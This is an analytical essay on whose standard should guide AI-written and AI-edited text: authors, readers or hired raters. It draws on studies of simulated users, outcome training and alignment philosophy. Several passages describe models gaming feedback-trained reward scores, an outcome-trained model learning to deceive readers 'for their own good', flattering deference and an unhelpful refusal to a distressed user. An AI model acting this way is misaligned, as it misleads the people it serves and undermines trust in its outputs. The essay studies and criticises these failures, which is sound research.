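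*A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026) is the best check on simulated users. Thirty people each revised ten summaries for either children or busy managers. One group received summaries from a model that learned nothing, another from a model that was given their recent edits, and a third from a model that kept a running list of their preferences. Only the third group's summaries needed less editing by the end, but all eight people in that group seemed to have simply cut out sentences. This may be a sign of fatigue, so a drop in editing doesn't necessarily mean that the model is improving.

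GPT-4o edited quite differently from people in the same role. Its revisions for children averaged 157 tokens, while people's averaged 88. The model that kept a list also recorded that a user had "shortened the summary significantly", but not by how much, and its later summaries were no shorter.

People also correct a model by replying to it. *UPSHIFT* (2026) learns from these replies, assuming that they are, on average, attempts to get a more satisfying answer. It lists the exceptions: the model may misunderstand the reply, the user may have moved on to the next step, or the user's goals may have changed. For example, a user who has moved on might reply "Now write one for my landlord," which doesn't criticize the previous letter.

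### Learning from what readers achieve

Outcome training would let the text that helps readers most win, whoever wrote it and whoever liked it. A developer would generate several versions of a medicine leaflet, give them to patients at random, record what the patients could do afterwards, and maximise

average reader success − β × drift from the starting model

Training on a recorded outcome relies on the assumption that the outcome covers what readers need. If readers are tested only on the dose, a medicine leaflet that omits the side effects can still score well.

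Noise makes this expensive. Suppose that 70% of patients take the right dose after reading one leaflet and 75% after reading another. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level of significance, a developer needs about

7.84 × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 0.05² ≈ 1,250 readers per leaflet

In the experiment with step-by-step plans, 4,388 attempts cost about $4,000, including the users' comparisons. At that rate, comparing these two leaflets would cost about $2,300, whereas a rater can compare them in a few minutes. Training can tolerate noisier measurements, because a model that predicts reader success can pool small amounts of evidence from thousands of texts. But this predictor is a kind of reward model, and a developer can over-optimise against it like any other.

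Delay is harder to get around. As the model changes, it produces texts unlike those in the earlier data, so the developer has to collect new outcomes. If each outcome takes three months to appear, five rounds take 15 months, and several new generations of models may come out by then. A same-day comprehension test would be much faster, but the model would then learn to write for the test.

Developers can collect users' reactions quickly. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model trained on simple positive signals from real users instead of hired annotators. In live tests, models trained with this reward model received significantly more positive feedback, but their behaviour got worse in other ways and they had new opportunities to game the score. The paper leaves long-term measures such as retention to future work. Even retention is a doubtful sign of reader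 utility, since a patient may return to a chatbot because its first explanation was confusing.

### When a developer wants all three

A developer could score a text on all three standards and combine the scores. The scores below are invented, for three versions of a text. Author approval is the chance that the author accepts the text, reader success is the chance that a reader can use it, and the rater score comes from a reward model.

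| | Author approval | Reader success | Rater score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.8 |

Authors would choose A, readers do best with B, and raters prefer C. Adding the scores with equal weights picks B.

Tripling the spread of the rater scores around 0.6 changes them to 0.0, 0.6 and 1.2. The raters' ranking of the texts stays the same, and nothing changes for the authors or readers. But the sums become 1.4, 2.0 and 2.2, so C now has the highest total. Equal weights are therefore meaningful only when the scores share a common scale.

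This can easily happen by accident. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 0.2 between the scores of B and C means raters choose C about 55% of the time, and a gap of 0.6 means about 65%. If a developer coaches its raters until they agree more often, or discards the pairs they disagree on, the gaps grow and rater preference counts for more in the total.

A sum also hides which standard a text fails. A text with scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.6 would tie with B, despite being much worse for readers. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026) reports a related problem in training models to play people in conversations. Merging several scores into one weakened learning on minor measures, such as whether a character kept a secret. The researchers did better by giving the model written feedback on each measure. (They call their method DITTO too, but it has no connection with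 Shaikh and colleagues'.)

A developer can also set a minimum for one standard and maximise another. If author approval must be at least 0.5, C is excluded and B has the highest reader success of the rest. Raising the minimum to 0.7 leaves only A. Stretching the rater scores changes neither result. The minimum is also easy to interpret, because a developer can ask authors whether they would accept a text, whereas a rater score of 0.5 means nothing by itself.

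A minimum author approval of 0.5 would reject a text that scored 0.49 even if every reader succeeded with it, and it doesn't help choose between versions when none of them passes. The minimum must also apply to each text separately, because a model could reach an average of 0.5 across all texts by satisfying half of the authors completely and ignoring what the other half meant.

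## Who should decide when the standards conflict

A developer that requires a minimum level of author approval gives authors a veto, while one that maximises reader success puts readers first. Experiments can measure how well a text meets each standard, but they can't determine which should take priority. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) argues that an AI system can be aligned only relative to some principal, the term in economics for someone who delegates a task to an agent. A system can therefore serve one principal well while failing another. He distinguishes the people who build, sell or use a system from the people it affects, and expects the most serious failures where these are different people. The hospital office that orders a plainer medicine leaflet is in the first group, and the patient who has to follow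 it is in the second.

### Six things to align a model with

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes six possible targets and finds a problem with each:

| Target | The model does what… | Gabriel's main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | the person says | Literal obedience can be disastrous, as King Midas found when everything he touched turned to gold |
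| Expressed intentions | the person means | People can mean to do something harmful or ill-informed |
| Revealed preferences | the person's choices suggest they prefer | People choose things that harm them, and people who have had little may learn to want little |
| Informed preferences | the person would want if rational and informed | A rational and informed person can still want to do harm |
| Interests | is objectively best for the person | Something can be in a person's interest and still be wrong, such as stealing |
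| Values | it morally ought to do, as an individual or society defines this | People disagree about values and about who may choose them |

Author intent mostly belongs with expressed intentions, although an author who approves a change after comparing both versions has something closer to an informed preference. Reader utility resembles interests but is narrower, because a text can help someone understand or decide without improving their life overall. Rater preference resembles revealed preference in that developers infer it from choices, but someone paid to choose between two summaries of a stranger's post reveals little about what they want for themselves.

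The match is imperfect because Gabriel mostly discusses one person using one AI system. His list concerns which fact about a person should guide the model, whereas the three standards also specify which person. A developer could serve an author's interests instead of his intentions, for example by toning down the tenant's letter to improve his chances of getting his fridge repaired. It could also serve readers' revealed preferences by counting their clicks. So even if interests matter more than preferences, it doesn't follow that readers matter more than authors.

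Gabriel favours values because they can combine a person's wishes with limits on those wishes. John Stuart Mill's harm principle, for instance, lets people do as they like unless they harm someone else. Gabriel also thinks the main task is to find principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair, rather than discover the true moral theory. Authors, readers and raters can each offer a principle of this kind.

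### The author's argument

1. A text in a person's name speaks for that person, who has to answer for it.
2. Nobody may speak for someone else without their consent.
3. Changing what the text says changes what its author appears to have said.
4. So changes need the author's consent.

Immanuel Kant made a similar argument in 1785, when other publishers were reprinting his works without permission. According to Primary Sources on Copyright, an archive of historical documents, he accused them of acting for the author without authority, rather than of stealing intellectual property. He saw a book as a tool for conveying the author's thoughts. In Project Gutenberg's translation of his essay, publishing is "the transacting of business in the name of another, namely, the author". C4SIF (2026), a group that opposes intellectual property, quotes an account of one practical harm to readers, who couldn't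 tell that the errors in such editions were the publisher's fault.

A model's edits can do the same harm. Claude 3.5 Haiku reversed a student's argument about self-driving cars, and if the student had handed in the new version, the teacher would have blamed the student.

Many outputs, however, aren't written in the author's name, so the first premise doesn't cover them. A manager who asks for a three-line summary of a report gets a text about the report, and a journalist doesn't need a politician's permission to paraphrase a speech. An author could reply that a summary still attributes claims to the author, as "The researchers found that the drug is safe" does even though the researchers didn't write it. This is a good reply, but it supports a weaker conclusion, that authors have a right to accurate reporting while somebody else decides the length, wording and emphasis.

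In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) imagine a survey in which most users say they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted short stories. A simple vote would allow the model, but they suggest the developer might let copyright holders veto it. They appeal to the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which holds that principles must be ones nobody could reasonably reject. A novelist can reasonably object to a model that reproduces her story, but she has much weaker grounds for objecting to an accurate two-line description of it, so the veto doesn't obviously extend to summaries.

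Consent is also hard to get from people who can't be reached. When real agreement is unavailable, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest relying on what people would agree to if asked. For an old Reddit post, someone would have to guess what the poster would have accepted. That guess is a third-party label, so it can be wrong in the same ways as any other outsider's judgment of what the poster wanted.

### The reader's argument

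1. People ask for outputs so that somebody can use them.
2. The person who uses a bad output bears most of the cost.
3. Those who bear the cost of a mistake should have the most say in how to avoid it.
4. So a model should produce whatever serves the reader best.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues support something like the third premise. For judgments of harm, they suggest choosing annotators from the people the harm would affect most directly. This could be fairer, and those people also tend to know more about the effects. When disagreement is serious, a developer might even side with whoever objects most strongly.

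But readers who are given a say may not choose what serves them best. Users who chose between step-by-step plans did little better than chance at picking the one that would help them more. The conclusion follows from the third premise only if we add that readers would want the text that works, whichever text they like. Kazeev and Phan (2026) defend this addition in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*. They argue that people say they want accuracy and honesty but reward flattery in the moment. They would judge a text by the outcome that matters for the user's own goal: a business plan by whether the business survives, and medical advice by what happens to patients.

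One worry is that this would let a model change what people said whenever the new version was more useful. Suppose a paper reports that a drug helps some patients, and an exaggerated summary raises the share of suitable patients who take the drug from 60% to 75%. Judged only by patients' health, the exaggerated summary is better. Kazeev and Phan call this the paternalism loophole. A model that learns only from outcomes can't distinguish good advice from a beneficial lie, so it would learn to deceive people for their own good.

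They reply that honesty should be a limit on what the model may do, rather than one more quality in its score. If dishonesty loses the model 10 points, the exaggerated summary still comes out 5 points ahead. A 20-point penalty would prevent that, but not a lie that raised the share by 25 points. A strict limit rules out both, however large the benefit. The model may still choose what to emphasize and what order to give information in, as an honest doctor would.

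This deals with false reports of what somebody said, but some rewriting deceives nobody. A model could give a gloomy novel a happy ending, clearly label the result as an adaptation, and please more readers than the original did. Any legitimate complaint the novelist still has must rest on the argument for author intent, because readers have lost nothing.

### The raters' argument

1. Authors and readers both have an interest in how a dispute between them ends.
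2. Someone without such an interest should settle it.
3. Hired raters have no such interest, and a representative group of them can speak for the public.
4. So raters should decide.

This gives raters the role that Coyne calls authority. He thinks that role probably also requires the developer to have agreed to accept their decisions. It is hard to check whether any developer's raters are representative. According to Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, the makers of major models virtually stopped reporting on raters' backgrounds and training after 2022. Developers also tend to reduce several raters' opinions to a single verdict. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank cite an analysis of two collections in which raters disagreed on more than 30% of examples and fewer than a quarter of the disagreements were plain mistakes. They recommend publishing each rater's choice. When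 a decision has to be made, they suggest following courts, which issue one binding ruling but record the dissenting opinions.

The main objection to raters is that their impartiality comes from having nothing at stake and not knowing enough. Kazeev and Phan argue that people who judge work outside their expertise fall back on fluency, confidence and length. But people who know the material well can also disagree. In *What Breaks When Facts Become Stories?* (2026), a study of how models retell real events, three of the researchers relabelled 50 cases on which AI judges had disagreed. In 18 of these, the dispute was over whether a change was legitimate storytelling. One researcher thought nearly all 18 were legitimate, while another thought most of them distorted who was accountable for what. Their agreement was slightly worse than chance (a kappa of −0.07). The cases were unusually hard, so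 the result doesn't show how often people disagree about ordinary ones, but conflicts between authors and readers may well be hard in the same way.

Defenders of raters could point out that jurors also have no stake in the case and know nothing about it at first, so courts show them evidence. A developer could likewise show raters the author's explanation of what she meant and the results of a test on readers. The raters would then weigh author intent and reader utility instead of picking the text they liked.

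Asking a panel about every text would take far too long, but a developer could ask one to decide general rules. For example, a panel could spend a day on whether a model may drop a scientist's caveats from a leaflet for patients, and the developer could apply the answer to a million leaflets.

### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the common assumption in AI research that aligning a model means satisfying one person's preferences or the combined preferences of many. They argue that people form preferences from their values and reasons, revise them as they learn, and want different things in different settings. A preference is therefore better treated as evidence of what someone values than as the target itself.

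The argument applies especially to raters, who judge, for example, how well a response follows its instructions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call these "goodness-of-a-kind" judgments. A rater with no interest in gymnastics can still recognise a good summary of a post about taking it up. On this view, OpenAI's summarising models learned a standard for summaries, and the raters' choices were evidence of that standard.

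Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that a model should follow standards that suit its social role, and that everyone with a stake should help negotiate those standards. They suggest that a general assistant should admit uncertainty about what a person wants, help with hard choices without making them, respect the person's values and let those values change without manipulation, and avoid harming others.

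*Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how much a chatbot's role can matter. A user tells a chatbot that they are lonely and depressed, and it replies that it can't discuss their personal life and that they should look for help elsewhere. This could be a sensible boundary for a maths tutor, but it would look like a serious fault in an app that screens people for mental health problems. Similarly, a ghostwriter may invent a whole paragraph for a client to approve, but a proofreader who did so would be overstepping.

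Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also separate the standard a developer is trying to meet from the procedure it uses to meet it. A developer can believe that author intent is the right standard for a summary and still rely on raters, if their votes are the best available estimate of what authors meant. The question of who should decide therefore covers both whose purposes a text should serve and whose judgments to collect, and much of the case for raters concerns only the second.

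Kazeev and Phan agree that preferences are the wrong target but don't trust negotiation to replace them, because people with bad values may agree on bad rules. Where people see bribery as an ordinary way to get things done, for example, they could agree that a model should help with it. Kazeev and Phan would instead set accuracy, honesty and lawfulness as limits in advance and let people differ within them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could answer that the victims of bribery would have good reason to reject such a rule. But people can disagree about what counts as a good reason, so this answer still requires judgment.

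Negotiated standards may also go out of date. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) accepts this account of raters' choices but points out that training fixes their judgments as they were when collected. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) extends the earlier worry about image generators to AI systems in general, arguing that using them can change what people want. If writers who have used AI editors for years negotiated a standard for good editing, it might include habits they picked up from those editors.

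### Five cases

The invented cases below make the arguments easier to judge by applying them to particular texts. The entries under raters are guesses based on the preferences for fluent and confident writing described earlier.

| Case | If the author decides | If reader utility decides | If raters decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| A poet asks a model to edit her poem | Only the changes she accepts | Whatever readers get most from, if anyone can measure it | Probably a smoother poem |
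| A publisher uses a model to translate a novel | The novelist's meaning and style in a new language | A version that new readers can follow | The more fluent version, unless the raters know both languages |
| A hospital uses a model to summarise a paper for patients | A summary that the researchers approve | The summary that leads to the best-informed decisions | A clear and confident summary |
| A programmer asks a model to tidy her code, and only she knows why one line is there | The line stays | Whichever version works best for the people who depend on it | The tidier code |
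| A seller asks for a misleading advertisement | The misleading advertisement | An honest account of the product | Probably the more persuasive advertisement |

The case for deferring to the author is strongest for a poem. If a poet deliberately ends on a flat line and most readers would prefer a musical one, the choice is still hers, because it is her poem and they can read something else. But her right to keep the line doesn't make it good. If she asks whether the ending works, she wants to know how it would strike other people, so a model that praises it out of deference has failed her.

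The people who matter most in the novel case can't check the translation, because the novelist may not read the new language and the readers usually can't read the original. A translation also changes every word, so requiring the author's consent to each change would make it impossible. The novelist can instead consent to a translator and to general policies, such as keeping long sentences long. Reader utility alone would allow the translator to smooth out every sentence that was awkward on purpose. Of the five cases, this one is the best suited to outside judges, provided they know both languages. Their judgments would be evidence of whether the translation matches the novel, and their own taste in novels would be irrelevant.

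The summary of the paper should put patients' needs first, since they may take the drug. The researchers can insist that it not misreport their findings, but letting them approve it would give them too much power. If their abstract called the drug "well tolerated" although a fifth of trial participants had stopped taking it because of nausea, patients would need to know that number even if the researchers preferred the phrase. Reader utility is a bad target here only if the developer measures it badly, for example by counting how many patients take the drug instead of how many make a well-informed choice.

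The programmer's case looks like the poet's because both want to keep a line that outsiders would remove. Suppose the programmer's line makes the program wait two seconds before it retries a payment. A rater would see a pointless delay, and the automatic tests would pass without it. But the programmer knows that the bank's server sometimes charges a customer twice if the second request comes too soon. Her opinion should count because of what she knows, so she should be overruled if she is wrong. If the bank fixed its server last year, the line can go. The poet's right to decide on the poem's last line doesn't depend on any such fact.

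A model can often get such knowledge by asking. If there is a 5% chance that the line prevents $10,000 worth of double charges, removing it without asking has an expected cost of

0.05 × $10,000 = $500

and a question takes a minute of the programmer's time. The model could then add her reason as a comment in the code, so that the next person doesn't have to ask.

In the advertisement, the seller's intention is clear but deserves no help. Under the argument for author intent, people can veto changes to their own words but have no right to someone else's assistance, so a model can refuse to write the advertisement without attributing to the seller anything they didn't say. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) calls a system directly aligned if it follows its operator's goals, and socially aligned if it also takes account of harm to other people. A system that writes a misleading advertisement can be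 directly aligned without being socially aligned.

Reader utility goes too far in the other direction. The most useful advertisement for a shopper might mention that a rival sells the same thing for less, and nobody expects sellers to do that. Kazeev and Phan compromise by allowing a model to draft a persuasive pitch but not to fabricate a testimonial. They admit that where to draw the line is partly a practical matter, since users will abandon an assistant that scolds everyone who wants a sales pitch. Raters are little help unless they can check the claims, because a good lie may persuade them as easily as it persuades shoppers.

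### Whose name, and who relies on it

None of the three parties gets all five cases right. A more promising view is that the decision depends on whose name the text carries and who relies on it. The person named decides what the text says on their behalf. People who rely on the text can insist that it not deceive them, and if it carries someone else's name, their needs also determine what it includes.

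| | Nobody relies on it for much | Someone relies on it |
|---|---|---|
| In the author's name | The author decides, as with the poem | The author decides what to say but may not deceive, as with the advertisement |
| In someone else's name | Whoever issues it decides, perhaps using raters, as with an automatic preview of a forum post | Reader utility decides, but the text must report the author accurately, as with the summary for patients |

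This view explains some disagreements about the Reddit experiment. A fan who posts a TL;DR under her own username is speaking for herself, so "Emma music gud yes very love magic" is hers to keep. If a website displays an automatic summary above her post, the website's operator is speaking and can reasonably choose a plainer sentence. OpenAI's six criteria for a good summary didn't cover whose name it would carry, so raters couldn't tell which of these uses the summary was for. The view also explains why a developer might choose different versions from the earlier example of three texts. Version A, which authors liked best, would suit a letter in the author's name, and version B, which readers used most successfully, would suit a summary for patients.

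It also has some theoretical support. In John Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment, people choose principles without knowing their position in society. Gabriel expects that they would choose different principles for different kinds of AI system. Someone who didn't know whether they would be the poet or one of her readers would probably let the poet decide, because she has much more to lose from an unwanted change. Someone who might be either the researcher or the patient would probably put the patient first, for the same reason.

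The view works less well when the person named on a text is not the one who relies on it. A medicine leaflet carries the manufacturer's name, but patients rely on it. Under this view, the manufacturer may not deceive them, but a truthful leaflet could still mention a rare side effect only once, near the end. So, as with the tenant's letter to his landlord, a developer also needs to know what the author owes the reader. Laws and professional rules help answer that for medicines, but few such rules exist for forum posts.

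Sometimes the author and the reader are the same person at different times. A student who asks a model to tidy her lecture notes may want to keep her shorthand today but need full sentences when she revises in June. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss adding up a person's preferences at different times, and point out that it is hard to say how much each time should count. A model doesn't have to settle this. It can warn the student that she may not understand the shorthand by June and let her choose, since she will be the one affected.

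The programmer's code is a different kind of failure, because the reason to consult her is neither any company record that she wrote the line nor customers' reliance on it. The model should consult her because she has information that nobody else has. An author's knowledge therefore has to count separately from the author's name, and it can matter even when somebody else signs the text. For example, a hospital that summarises a paper should ask the researchers about an ambiguous result, although the hospital has the final say over the wording.

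Names can also be unclear or easy to manipulate. A translated novel usually carries both the novelist's name and the translator's. A developer could label every rewritten post "AI summary" and claim that it no longer represents the poster, even if hurried readers ignore the label and blame the poster for the content. One test is to show people the page and ask whose words they just read. If a third of them name the poster, the label has failed, and the poster should still have a say in the summary.

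When one text has to serve both author and reader, it can often be split. A manufacturer can describe its medicine in its own leaflet, and a hospital can add a page of advice under its own name. Each party is then responsible for its own text, and patients can see who is telling them what. A small bottle may have room for only one sentence of warning, which can't be split this way. That sentence should put the patient's needs first, because a patient who misses the warning may be seriously hurt, while the manufacturer stands to lose some sales.
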